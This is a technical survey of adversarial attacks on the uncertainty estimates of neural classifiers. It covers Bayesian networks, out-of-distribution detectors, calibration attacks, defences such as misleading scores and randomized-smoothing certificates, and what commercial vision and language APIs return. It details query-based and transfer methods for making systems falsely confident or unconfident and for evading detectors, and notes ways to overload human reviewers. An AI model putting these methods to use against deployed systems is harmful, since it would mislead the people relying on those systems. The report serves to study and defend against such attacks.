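A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, called the posterior, instead of one fixed set of weights. It makes a prediction by drawing many sets of weights from the posterior and averaging the outputs of the resulting networks. Computing the exact posterior is generally infeasible. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples that approximate it, while variational inference fits a simpler distribution with less computation.

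*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) gives a theoretical reason why these networks might resist attack. Two networks can give the same outputs on natural data but have opposite gradients in directions that lead away from the data. If the posterior contains both kinds equally, their gradients cancel when averaged. The proof requires infinitely wide networks, an exact posterior and data that lie on a flat surface.

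The cancellation protects the average but not the spread. Suppose that all the sampled networks give the same output f for an input, and that network i has slope gᵢ in a direction away from the data. After a step of length t, its output is f + t·gᵢ. The slopes average to zero, so the average output stays at f, but the variance rises from zero to

t² · Var(g)

The formula is derived here, and the 2022 paper notes that the variance of the gradient does not vanish. An attacker who wants the networks to disagree can therefore step in either direction without knowing the sign of any gradient, and the predicted label may not change.

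The 2022 paper's black-box test used the ZOO attack on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing). It measured the largest change in any class probability, averaged over images, so the results cover confidence as well as labels. ZOO changed the outputs of ordinary networks the most and those of networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo the least. However, ZOO is a weak test of the Bayesian networks because it estimates the same average gradient that the theory predicts will cancel.

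Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2020) had already tried a genetic search, which needs no gradients, in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*. The search uses N candidate perturbations, each of which changes every pixel by +ε or −ε, and favours those that most lower the network's average probability for the correct class.

On networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the search was up to 40% more effective than projected gradient descent on MNIST and up to 30% on Fashion-MNIST. Projected gradient descent ran for only five steps, so part of the difference may come from a weak white-box attack. ZOO did no better than gradient descent on the MNIST networks, as expected from the cancellation. The search takes N(G + 1) queries for G generations, but Yuan and colleagues don't give a query count.

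They designed their attack to change the label, not the uncertainty. Its successes still imply that an underconfidence attack is possible, because an attacker can use label queries to stop just short of the decision boundary. The result gives no information about overconfidence attacks or the spread of the sampled networks.

*Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) found conceptual and experimental errors in earlier work claiming that Bayesian networks are naturally robust. Relatively simple attacks caused even networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to give wrong labels, and also defeated the use of uncertainty to detect altered or unfamiliar inputs.

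### Attacks on the Bayesian prediction itself

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) describes attacks that target uncertainty directly. One of its white-box attacks moves an average over the model's predictive distribution, such as the mean, towards a chosen value. At each step, the attack draws weights and outcomes from the model, uses them to estimate the average and its gradient, and adjusts the input accordingly. To raise the entropy of a digit classifier's prediction, the attacker sets a target probability of 0.1 for each of the ten digits. Another attack pushes the whole predictive distribution towards a target distribution by minimizing the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two.

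The classifier was a small Bayesian network with two hidden layers of ten units, trained on MNIST by variational inference. The unfamiliar inputs were images of the letters A to J. Before the attack, entropy was low for digits and high for letters. The attacker could change each image by a total distance of 0.5. With 784 pixels and values from 0 to 1, an evenly spread change of that size is about 0.018 per pixel, or between four and five grey levels in an 8-bit image.

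At that distance, the attack raised the entropy of digits so much that the network became nearly useless for detecting letters. Lowering the entropy of letters was harder, but an attack at the same distance still removed almost all of the difference in entropy between letters and digits. Before the attack, a system that kept only the lowest-entropy predictions was highly accurate on an equal mix of letters and digits. Afterwards, its accuracy dropped sharply, however many predictions it kept.

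Simple linear regression shows what limits an attack on the spread. If the noise variance σ² is known, the variance of a prediction for input x is

σ² + xᵀΛ⁻¹x

where the matrix Λ combines the prior with the training inputs. Changing x cannot affect the first term. The second reflects how little the data reveal about that region, and it shrinks as the training set grows. With 10 training examples, Arce and colleagues could raise the variance by moving inputs away from the data. With 1,000, they expected little effect, but the attack worked when the two input variables had a correlation of about 0.98, because some regions then had few examples nearby.

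The group also computed attacks on a substitute model and applied them to a target without sending it any queries. The main target was a Bayesian network with three hidden units that predicts a wine's quality from 11 measurements. The attacker tried to raise an estimated market value to 3. When the attacker knew the training data but not the architecture, the attack worked almost as well as with full access. The typical error was 0.43 when the attacker had seven of the most informative measurements, 0.73 with a third of the training data, and 1.36 with seven of the least informative measurements.

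Attacks that aimed to double both the mean and the standard deviation of the predicted quality also transferred well, except with the least informative measurements. But attacks on the spread alone may not transfer as well. In a test on synthetic data, the attacker had a different dataset from the same source and a different prior, and tried to quadruple the variance without moving the mean. No attack succeeded at any perturbation size, probably because two datasets from one source give similar estimates of the mean but leave different regions poorly covered. The attacks on the wine data may therefore have succeeded more by shifting the mean than by widening the spread.

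Arce and colleagues suggest that an attacker who sees the target's outputs could use them to improve the substitute. This would turn the transfer attack into a query attack, but their experiments don't include it.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector scores how much an input differs from the training data, and the system rejects the input if the score exceeds a threshold. The score may simply rise as softmax confidence falls or as entropy rises. An attacker can lower the score of an unfamiliar input so that the system accepts it, or raise the score of a familiar one so that the system rejects it.

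White-box attacks defeat out-of-distribution detectors that have no special defence. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) reports that three well-known detectors failed drastically even with very small perturbations. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022), a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.995 before the attack. AUROC here is the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a random familiar one. Ten gradient steps with an ε of 8/255 reduced the AUROC to 0.495 when the attacker altered only the unfamiliar images, and to 0.000 when the attacker altered both kinds.

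Testing an uncertainty estimate with attacks on the label, such as those in AutoAttack, can make it look safer than it is. For one defended model in the 2022 paper, a label attack left the detector's AUROC at 0.813, while an attack on the detector itself reduced it to 0.544.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) ran the least demanding black-box test in *ATOM*. They made 75 corrupted copies of each unfamiliar image, using 15 types of corruption at five strengths, and kept the copy with the lowest detector score. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that the system accepted, with the threshold set to reject 5% of familiar ones. Outlier Exposure and ATOM both train the detector on extra unfamiliar images, and ATOM also trains it on attacked ones.

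| Detector and familiar data | Unaltered | Best of 75 corruptions | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, CIFAR-10 | 50.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Outlier Exposure, CIFAR-10 | 3.7% | 56.3% | 99.9% |
| ATOM, CIFAR-10 | 1.7% | 25.3% | 20.6% |
| Outlier Exposure, CIFAR-100 | 49.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| ATOM, CIFAR-100 | 32.3% | 93.2% | 38.7% |

ATOM's training on CIFAR-100 protected it fairly well from the white-box attack but hardly at all from the corruptions. The white-box attacker could make only a small change to each pixel, while corruptions such as blur or fog can change an image much more. An attacker who doesn't need the change to be invisible could therefore do more damage than the white-box figure suggests.

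An attacker doesn't need the score for this attack. The system accepts the lowest-scoring copy exactly when it accepts at least one of the 75, so an attacker who sees only "accept" or "reject" can send the copies one by one and stop at the first acceptance. The success rate is the same, and the average number of queries is lower (derived here).

In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) ran a stronger search on a detector trained to resist attacks. They adapted Square Attack to keep a square only if it moved the prediction's entropy in the desired direction, and ran it for 1,000 iterations. They also tried perturbations made for a different robust detector, which need no queries to the target. The table shows the AUROC when the attacker altered both familiar and unfamiliar images, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data.

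| Unfamiliar images | No attack | Transfer | Square Attack | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.692 | 0.686 | 0.455 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.950 | 0.835 | 0.808 | 0.575 |

Square Attack lowered AUROC by about two fifths as much as the white-box attack did, and the transferred perturbations lowered it by nearly as much as Square Attack. An attacker with a similar detector would therefore gain little by running Square Attack, at 1,000 queries per image, instead of transferring perturbations. Both attacks were tested on a defended detector, so the results are weak evidence of how hard it is to attack an ordinary one.

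Testers who rely on gradients can also overestimate a detector's robustness. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), attacks on some digit models often got stuck where the output was completely flat and the gradient was zero. Querying the scores after small input changes would reveal no difference there either. Another detector in that study looked much more robust when the evaluation left out transfer attacks.

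### Which kinds of access the tests cover

An empty cell means that the tests described here don't cover that case. The AURC results come from the ACE experiments.

| Method | Strongest access tested, and result | Black-box feedback | Black-box result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | White-box: sets of nearly every class | | |
| Monte Carlo dropout | White-box: variance near 10⁻⁴, accuracy unchanged | Labels, with a substitute (ACE) | AURC more than doubled |
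| Deep ensembles | White-box: variance near 10⁻⁶, accuracy unchanged | Labels, with a substitute (ACE) | AURC more than quadrupled with a matching substitute |
| DUQ | White-box: small perturbations spoil rejection | | |
| Segmentation uncertainty | White-box: lower uncertainty at every pixel in two examples | | |
| Bayesian networks, average prediction | White-box: attacks broke even networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Class probabilities, query count not given | Genetic search up to 40% more effective than a short gradient attack |
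| Bayesian networks, entropy or spread | White-box: entropy barely separates digits from letters | None, substitute only | Worked on wine data when the mean also moved; failed on the spread alone |
| Outlier Exposure detector, CIFAR-10 | White-box: accepts 99.9% of unfamiliar images | Detector score, 75 queries | Accepts 56.3%, up from 3.7% |
| HALO detector, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | White-box: AUROC from 0.857 to 0.455 | Entropy, 1,000 iterations | AUROC from 0.857 to 0.686 |

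## Defences, measured and proved

Most of the attacks described so far were tested on undefended models. Obadinma and colleagues tested nine defences against one of them, the maximum-miscalibration attack with score queries. This attack lowers the model's confidence in right answers and raises its confidence in wrong ones, without changing any label. The table gives the results for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100.

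| Defence | How it works | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.881 | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | Divides all logits by one number | 0.880 | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Multi-domain temperature scaling | Predicts a temperature for each image | 0.880 | 0.068 | 0.617 |
| Splines | Converts confidences along a fitted curve | 0.876 | 0.020 | 0.681 |
| Confidence-accuracy penalty | Penalizes gaps between the two during training | 0.866 | 0.049 | 0.604 |
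| Sharpness-aware minimization | Seeks weights whose neighbours also have a low loss | 0.882 | 0.033 | 0.609 |
| Adversarial training | Trains on images attacked to change the label | 0.790 | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Calibration attack adversarial training | Trains on images attacked to change the confidence | 0.842 | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| Adversarial Attack on Attackers | Returns misleading scores | 0.880 | 0.038 | 0.225 |
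| Compression scaling | Moves all confidences into a high range | 0.880 | 0.051 | 0.218 |

### Recalibration

Temperature scaling fits a single parameter, T, on unattacked images, so it corrects the model's average miscalibration on those images. After the attack, the ECE was slightly higher with temperature scaling than with no defence. This is probably because the network was overconfident on clean images, which calls for a T above 1. A T above 1 flattens every prediction, so it further reduces the confidence in correct answers that the attack had already lowered.

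Multi-domain temperature scaling learns separate temperatures for clean images, underconfidence attacks and overconfidence attacks, then uses the network's internal features to predict a temperature for each new image. It brought little benefit, partly because it had trouble identifying which attack an image had undergone.

How well splines work depends heavily on the dataset. Splines gave the worst ECE in the table, but on Caltech-101 they cut the vision transformer's post-attack ECE from 0.415 to 0.071. So an owner can't judge this method from a test on someone else's data.

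### Adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks each batch of training images and teaches the model to label the attacked versions correctly. Here the training attack could change each pixel by up to 0.1, twice the limit in the later test. This defence lowered the ECE after the attack to 0.431, but it also lowered accuracy on clean images by nine percentage points. The group writes in an appendix that its adversarial training does not compromise accuracy, but its own table contradicts this for this model. On GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs, the same defence lowered the ResNet's accuracy by only one percentage point and cut the ECE after the attack from 0.419 to 0.160.

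Training on attacks against confidence unexpectedly left a higher ECE than ordinary adversarial training. A likely reason is that the training images came from the group's gradient attack, which harmed this network much less than the query attack did. Underconfidence Adversarial Training, the 2026 method described earlier, uses stronger attacks.

Obadinma and colleagues also attacked three of the most robust CIFAR-100 models on RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers. The models' ECE after the attack was only 0.209 to 0.248. But even without an attack, their ECE was 0.137 to 0.190 and they labelled only 62% to 69% of images correctly.

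Adversarial training does better against small perturbations. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, tried four label-preserving gradient attacks on a ResNet50 for ImageNet. They used an ε of 2/255, about a sixth of the 0.05 above. The worst of the four raised the calibration error from 0.037 to 0.472 on an ordinary network. On an adversarially trained network, which again started out worse, it raised the error from 0.090 to 0.135.

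A 2026 defence applies the idea to CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, found that attacks on CLIP's label often leave it less uncertain than it was on the clean image. Their method turns the similarity cₖ between the image and each description, which lies between −1 and 1, into an amount of evidence:

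αₖ = exp((cₖ + 1) / 0.07)

With C classes, one part of the uncertainty is C / (Σₖ αₖ + C), which is high when there is little evidence for any class. Softmax probabilities don't reflect this part. If an image's similarities to two descriptions fall from 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.25 and 0.15, the probabilities stay the same because the difference is still 0.10, but the total evidence halves. Uncertainty-calibrated training therefore aligns the evidence for clean and attacked images across all classes, whereas earlier methods mostly pulled an attacked image towards the one correct description.

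Lu and colleagues report better-calibrated uncertainty and competitive robustness in experiments on 16 single-label image collections and one with several labels per image. They measured uncertainty under AutoAttack and the Carlini-Wagner attack, with an ε of 1/255. Both attacks try to change the label, so a defence's success against them is only weak evidence that it would stop an underconfidence attacker, who wants to raise the uncertainty. A model that becomes less sure whenever someone disturbs the image would help that attacker.

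### Misleading scores

Square Attack and similar searches keep a change if it shrinks the margin between the top class and the runner-up. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, alter the returned scores so that progress looks like failure. The simpler of their two versions has four steps:

1. Compute the true margin l between the two largest logits.
2. Divide the possible margins into intervals of width τ and find the centre of the one that contains l, which is c = (⌊l/τ⌋ + ½)·τ.
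3. Reflect the margin about that centre, to l′ = 2c − l.
4. Adjust the logits in 100 small optimization steps, aiming for the margin l′ and, at the same time, for the confidence that temperature scaling would give.

With the published τ of 6, when an attacker's change to the input shrinks the true margin from 5 to 1, the reported margin grows from 1 to 5, so the attacker discards the change. The label stays the same because the reported margin never becomes negative. On CIFAR-10, with an ε of 8/255, a defended network labelled 80.59% of images correctly after Square Attack made up to 2,500 queries per image. Adversarial training, the best earlier defence, reached 67.44%.

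The defence also stopped most of the calibration attacks. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet, the mean number of queries was 7.7 and the median was 31.5. If the mean again counts unfinished attacks as zeros and the median excludes them, at most half of the attacks finished, and more likely about one in seven. On the vision transformer, the mean was 0.8 and the median was 42, so at most 4% finished under the same assumption. This report derived the estimates for both models from these means and medians.

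However, honest users receive the same altered scores. A margin of l′ limits the confidence to 1/(1 + exp(−l′)), so no input with a reported margin of 1 can show more than 73%. Working through step 4 for a two-class model with the published settings and a temperature of 1 shows that the confidence target is too weak to prevent this. An input with a true confidence of 99.3% is reported at 73%, and vice versa. A system that abstains below 90% would then answer the less certain input and abstain on the more certain one.

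ECE is an average, so it can hide such swaps. Chen and colleagues report that their defence lowers the calibration error in all their tests. Obadinma and colleagues found the opposite on clean images in five of their six settings. On Caltech-101, for example, the vision transformer's ECE was 0.189 with the defence and 0.137 without it.

Misleading scores hinder only attackers who rely on scores. ACE takes its direction from a substitute model and queries the target only for labels, so it moves the true margin as before, and a white-box attacker can ignore the altered output. Chen and colleagues state that their method does not improve worst-case robustness. The method can also magnify a transferred attack's effect on the reported confidence. If such an attack lowers the true margin from 9 to 5, the true confidence in a two-class model is still 99.3%, but the reported margin falls from 9 to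 1 and the user sees about 73%.

Attackers with score queries can adapt too. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, noticed that a search can get past each misleading stretch by changing direction. Their attacker alternates between minimizing and maximizing the reported margin, switching whenever progress stops. This weakened even the second, smoother version of the defence, which was supposed to withstand adaptive attackers. On ImageNet, a network with that version had 61.7% accuracy under the ordinary attack and 41.5% under the alternating one.

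Their replacement divides each interval into narrow strips. As the true margin falls, the reported margin falls in every other strip and rises in the strips between. With the paper's illustrative settings (τ = 8), true margins of 3.6, 2.8 and 2.0 are reported as about 1.3, 4.4 and 1.8. The attacker can't tell which kind of strip an input is in, so neither a higher nor a lower reading is a reliable sign of progress. Fu and colleagues report higher accuracy under attack than with earlier add-on defences, even against the strongest adaptive attacks they tried.

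Those attacks all used scores and aimed to change the label. The method has no effect on label-only attacks, as the paper acknowledges. Any defence of this kind also has difficulty with attacks on confidence. An attacker who wants to change the label has to move the true margin, which the defence hides. But if people and software act on the altered score, a confidence attacker wants to move that score, and every query returns it. The feedback is then accurate, although the jumps between strips can still trap a simple search.

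### Compression scaling

Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues designed themselves, gave the lowest ECE after the attack in five of their six settings. It rests on the assumption that a good classifier is usually both right and confident, so that raising low scores will repair most of the damage. The method divides the confidence range into a few equal bins, usually three or four, and maps them onto the highest of fifteen narrower bins. With three bins, the simplest reading of the published formula is

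new confidence = 0.8 + 0.2 × old confidence

The software then finds the temperature that produces this confidence for each input, so the label stays the same.

On the CIFAR-100 ResNet, the attack leaves correct answers with an average confidence of about 0.44 and wrong ones with at least 0.95. The formula raises these confidences to about 0.89 and 0.99. The ECE should then be about 0.88 × 0.11 + 0.12 × 0.99, or 0.22 (derived here), which agrees with the measured 0.218.

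The defence's published expected calibration error (ECE) on clean data is harder to explain. The rule should raise the average clean confidence from 0.916 to 0.983, which is ten percentage points above the accuracy. The ECE can't be smaller than that gap, yet the table gives 0.051. Either the rule for clean images was different or the true ECE is about twice the published one.

Much of the protection comes from the narrow range of possible confidence scores. If every confidence lies between 0.8 and 1, the ECE of a model that is right 88% of the time can't exceed about 0.29, whatever an attacker does.

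Compression scaling, like any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores, does not change the AURC that results from the attack. For this model, an attack that ranks every mistake above every right answer gives an AURC of about 0.37, compared with 0.12 for a random ranking (both derived here). A system that abstains on scores below 0.9 would refuse a typical right answer, which now scores 0.89, and accept a typical wrong one, which scores 0.99.

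After this attack, filtering out the answers with the lowest confidence would remove mostly right answers. Obadinma and colleagues suggest that users could still use such a filter because mistakes may stay near the bottom of the scale, which may be true after a weak attack.

The test also seems to have involved an attacker who didn't see the defended scores. If the top class always scores at least 0.8, its lead over the runner-up is at least 0.6 and can't shrink to 0.01, where the attack stops. Yet the attacks finished after a median of 39 queries, about as many as the 41.5 on the undefended model, so they must have used the scores from before the scaling. An attacker who received only scaled scores could undo the formula by subtracting 0.8 and multiplying by 5, but rounding would then hide more, because a step of 0.01 in the scaled score corresponds to 0.05 in the original.

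### Detecting attacked inputs

Instead of repairing the confidence, an owner can try to recognize attacked inputs. Obadinma and colleagues tested three detectors, each of which trains a simple classifier on examples of clean and attacked images:

- Local intrinsic dimensionality estimates, from the distances to an image's nearest neighbours inside the network, how many directions the data spread in around it. Attacked images tend to have unusual values.
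- The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the network's internal representation of an image lies from the nearest class average, allowing for the normal spread of the class.
- SpectralDefense looks for unusual patterns in the image's Fourier spectrum, which shows how much fine and coarse detail it contains.

The table gives each detector's AUROC for telling attacked images from clean ones on CIFAR-100, in percent, so 50 is guessing.

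| Detector | Ordinary Square Attack | Underconfidence | Overconfidence | Maximum miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 90.1 | 54.2 | 63.9 | 54.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 99.8 | 90.2 | 78.1 | 89.4 |
| SpectralDefense | 100 | 70.5 | 52.3 | 71.6 |

The drop may be partly because the calibration attacks leave out Square Attack's initial stripes. The method of attack matters as well as its goal, since all three detectors still scored between 88.7 and 96.7 on overconfidence attacks made with gradients instead of queries.

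Even the Mahalanobis detector, with its score of 90.2, would be hard to use where attacks are rare. Its accuracy on underconfidence attacks was 80.5%. If it misses attacks and wrongly flags clean images at the same rate, and 10 of 10,000 images are attacks, it would catch about 8 of them and raise about 1,950 false alarms. If each alarm goes to a human reviewer, the detector would overload the reviewers, which is what an underconfidence attacker wants.

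Inspecting the model's reasoning may not reveal an attack either. The group drew heat maps of the image regions that most influenced the ResNet-50's decisions, and the maps hardly changed after an attack. Monitoring an account's queries can't catch an attack prepared entirely on a substitute model.

### A certificate for one confidence score

All the defences so far have been tested against particular attacks. A certificate instead gives a proven limit on the effect of any perturbation up to a given size, whether the attacker found the perturbation using labels, scores, a substitute model or full access to the model.

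The main method for large networks is randomized smoothing. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), the system adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If that label's true share of the votes is at least p, and p is above one half, no attacker can change the result by moving the input a distance of less than

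R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and distance is Euclidean, measured over all pixels. Moving the input only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so most of the votes must stay the same. *Position (2025)*, a paper on certified robustness, notes that this worst-case reasoning has given better certificates than other ways of analysing the noise.

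Votes don't show how confident the network is, because a copy classified at 51% counts the same as one at 99%. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, average the confidence scores of the noisy copies instead. If the true average lies between p₁ and p₂, then after any perturbation of size R or less the new average lies between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − R/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) + R/σ)

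In the worst case for the lower limit, the network gives a confidence of 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other, and the attacker moves straight towards the zero side.

Suppose the average over 100,000 copies is 0.90, with σ = 0.25. The true average could differ slightly from this sample average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on sampling error, gives a margin of √(ln(1/0.001) / 200,000), or 0.006. The true average is therefore at least p₁ = 0.894 and at most p₂ = 0.906, and each bound holds with a probability of at least 99.9%. For R = 0.25, R/σ is 1, so the lower limit is Φ(1.249 − 1) = Φ(0.249), or 0.598, and the upper limit is Φ(1.316 + 1) = Φ(2.316), or 0.990.

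| Largest perturbation R | Lowest possible confidence | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.894 | 0.906 |
| 0.05 | 0.853 | 0.935 |
| 0.10 | 0.802 | 0.957 |
| 0.25 | 0.598 | 0.990 |

If the system abstains below 0.80, no perturbation of size 0.10 or less can make it refuse this input. The label cannot change for perturbations up to 0.31, where the lower limit on confidence reaches one half. An attacker has little room to raise the confidence on this input, but for a wrong answer that starts at 0.50, the upper limit at R = 0.25 would be about 0.84, which is above the abstention threshold.

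These sizes are small. A distance of 0.25, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, changes each coordinate by about a sixth of one 8-bit step. On a 32 by 32 colour image, it changes each coordinate by slightly more than one step. ACE with an ε of 0.005 can move a 224 by 224 image by 1.9, and the calibration attacks with an ε of 0.05 can move it by 19.

More noise extends the certificate to larger R, because only the ratio R/σ matters. But it also makes the image harder to recognize, which lowers the average confidence and the accuracy. The method also takes a lot of computation, since 100,000 copies require 100,000 passes through the network for each input. With 1,000 copies, the sampling margin grows to 0.059 and the lower limit at R = 0.25 drops from 0.598 to 0.50.

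Kumar and colleagues get a better limit from the same passes by using the whole distribution of scores. If every noisy copy scores at least 0.85, the network can't be outputting 1 on one side of a boundary near this input and 0 on the other, so the worst case is milder. In this example, their second theorem raises the lower limit at R = 0.25 from 0.598 to at least 0.79 (calculated here).

The certificate covers only the smoothed average, so the system has to return that average to its users. The certificate also doesn't make the confidence accurate, since a network that is 90% confident and wrong can receive the same certificate as one that is 90% confident and right.

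Obadinma and colleagues computed these lower limits for 100 CIFAR-100 images, before and after attack. The underconfidence attacks reduced the limits slightly, but the difference was within the margin of error. Certified accuracy, however, was 74% on clean images and 59% on images from the underconfidence attack. The certificates did not apply to those attacks, because an ε of 0.05 allows far larger perturbations than they cover.

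### Certified calibration

An owner may care more about the reliability of the scores as a whole than about any single one. Emde and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, combine the individual certificates into a limit for a whole set of predictions. They start with the Brier score, the average squared gap between each confidence and 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. If the certificates also guarantee the labels, the worst case is simple. Every right answer drops to its lower limit lₙ and every wrong one rises to its upper limit uₙ:

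worst Brier score = (1/N) · [Σ over right answers (1 − lₙ)² + Σ over wrong answers uₙ²]

Ten predictions like the one above, eight right and two wrong, all with confidence 0.90, have a Brier score of 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9², or 0.17. At R = 0.25, the score can't exceed 0.8 × 0.402² + 0.2 × 0.990², or 0.33. In this example, the confidences that produce this bound also give the highest possible ECE, 0.52, up from 0.10.

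Pushing every confidence to its limit doesn't always maximise the ECE, because right and wrong answers in the same bin partly cancel. Suppose an attacker can lower the confidence of a right answer to 0.60 and raise that of a wrong one to 0.65. With bins of width 0.1, both land in the same bin, with an accuracy of 0.5 and an average confidence of 0.625, so the ECE is only 0.125. If the attacker instead keeps the wrong answer at 0.59, it falls in the next bin down and the ECE rises to 0.495.

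Finding the worst case therefore means choosing both a bin and a confidence for every prediction. Emde and colleagues write this as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and solve it approximately within minutes. On ImageNet, their solver found errors up to about 0.2 higher than a gradient search did.

The result is only an estimate of the worst ECE, because an approximate solution to a maximization problem can fall below the true maximum. The exact limit on the Brier score does give a proven limit on the ECE, because the ECE can't exceed the square root of the Brier score (derived here). The next table applies this to the group's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. The last column shows the best estimate after extra training on attacks against calibration.

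| Perturbation R | Certified accuracy | Estimated worst ECE | Proven limit on ECE | Estimate after calibration training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 0.109 | 0.295 | 0.100 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 0.278 | 0.331 | 0.271 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 0.493 | 0.537 | 0.413 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 0.564 | 0.602 | 0.471 |

Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model provably labels correctly under any perturbation of the given size. At R = 1, it is little more than a third. The worst ECE that the certificates allow at that size lies between 0.56 and 0.60, so the estimate is good for large perturbations. It is much less certain at R = 0.05, where the worst ECE lies between 0.109 and 0.295. The group computed these calibration figures only for predictions whose labels it could certify, so the figures don't cover the remaining images.

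The calibration training adds ten epochs on images perturbed to maximize the Brier score or the estimated ECE. It helped most at large perturbations and did not reduce certified accuracy in the group's main comparisons. On ImageNet the improvement was only one or two percentage points. The attacks in this training use the model's gradients, but the certificates don't depend on how an attacker searches.

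### Certified prediction sets

The limit on smoothed confidence can also protect the coverage of conformal prediction. Emde and colleagues mention earlier work that builds certified prediction sets from certified models. The following version is derived here from Kumar and colleagues' simpler theorem and ignores sampling error.

The developer first computes the usual cut-off from clean examples, using smoothed probabilities. Suppose that a label enters the set if its probability is at least t. For a clean input, the true label passes with a probability of at least 1 − α. An attacker who moves the input by at most R can lower the true label's probability from t to no less than

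t′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(t) − R/σ)

If the system uses t′ instead of t as its cut-off, every true label in the clean set is still in the set after the attack. The coverage guarantee of 1 − α therefore still holds, whatever the attacker knows or queries.

In the earlier example, a label needed a probability of 0.28 to enter the set, and an attack removed the true label, "wolf", by lowering its probability from 0.31 to 0.26. With σ = 0.25 and R = 0.05, the new cut-off is 0.217. The set keeps "wolf" and still excludes "fox", which has a probability of 0.19, so it is as useful as before the attack.

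With R = 0.25, the cut-off drops to 0.057 and "fox" also enters the set. Up to 17 labels can have a probability of 0.057 or more, compared with three at the cut-off of 0.28. The certificate prevents the attacker from removing the true label, but with R this large, the owner may get oversized sets on every input, the same result an underconfidence attacker would otherwise have to cause.

A network whose outputs provably can't change faster than a known rate offers a similar limit without thousands of noisy copies. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, which gave the limits on coverage described earlier, uses such a network. The owner has to train this kind of network, whereas smoothing can use an existing one, preferably one trained on noisy images.

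## What deployed services return, charge and monitor

Researchers ran most of the attacks described so far on their own copies of a model, which returned every score in full and cost nothing to query. A company that sells access to a model decides what each reply contains, what each query costs and how fast customers can send them. It can also watch for customers who seem to be searching for a weakness.

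### What a reply contains

Two large image-analysis services, Amazon's Rekognition and Google's Cloud Vision, answer score queries, but only for the labels they detect. Rekognition returns a confidence between 0 and 100 with each detection. Cloud Vision returns a score between 0 and 1 for each label, according to Google Cloud's developer reference page *AnnotateImageResponse*.

Attacks that aim to cause a wrong label have so far made poor use of such partial lists. Suya and colleagues adapted techniques from full-score attacks to lists of the top few classes. Their attack beat earlier ones that use such lists but did worse than attacks that use only the label. Anyone who sees the list also sees the label, so this is a gap in the research rather than a benefit of short lists. An attacker who targets confidence needs only the top score.

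Some Cloud Vision features return much coarser scores. SafeSearch, which checks for adult or violent content, rates each image on a five-level scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Google says this keeps results stable when it upgrades the model. It also means an attacker sees a change only when the score crosses one of four thresholds, compared with about a hundred for a score with two decimals. For text in images, by contrast, the service returns a confidence score for every page, paragraph, word and character.

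Some language services, by contrast, have stopped returning token probabilities (often called logprobs), which show how likely the model was to choose each word or piece of a word. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced this feature for Google's Gemini models in July 2025, but customers later found that it had stopped working on newer models. One customer, J_Kvt, asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*). According to the reply, the service was working as intended and no longer returned logprobs for the 3.X models. Reports about the older Gemini 2.5 conflict. J_Kvt could still get logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a customer in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* had lost them on 2.5 too.

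At OpenAI, access to token probabilities depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for these probabilities unless they have switched reasoning off. Users can't switch it off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so they get only text from those models. They can switch it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Even with reasoning off, support has been patchy. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a customer tested four earlier models. All four returned the probability of the chosen token, but three produced a server error when asked for two or more alternatives.

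Anthropic lets customers use its Claude models through software written for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* states that this route ignores requests for logprobs and always leaves the logprobs field in the response empty.

| Service | What it returns | Level of access |
|---|---|---|
| Rekognition | Detected labels with scores from 0 to 100 | Score queries, detected labels only |
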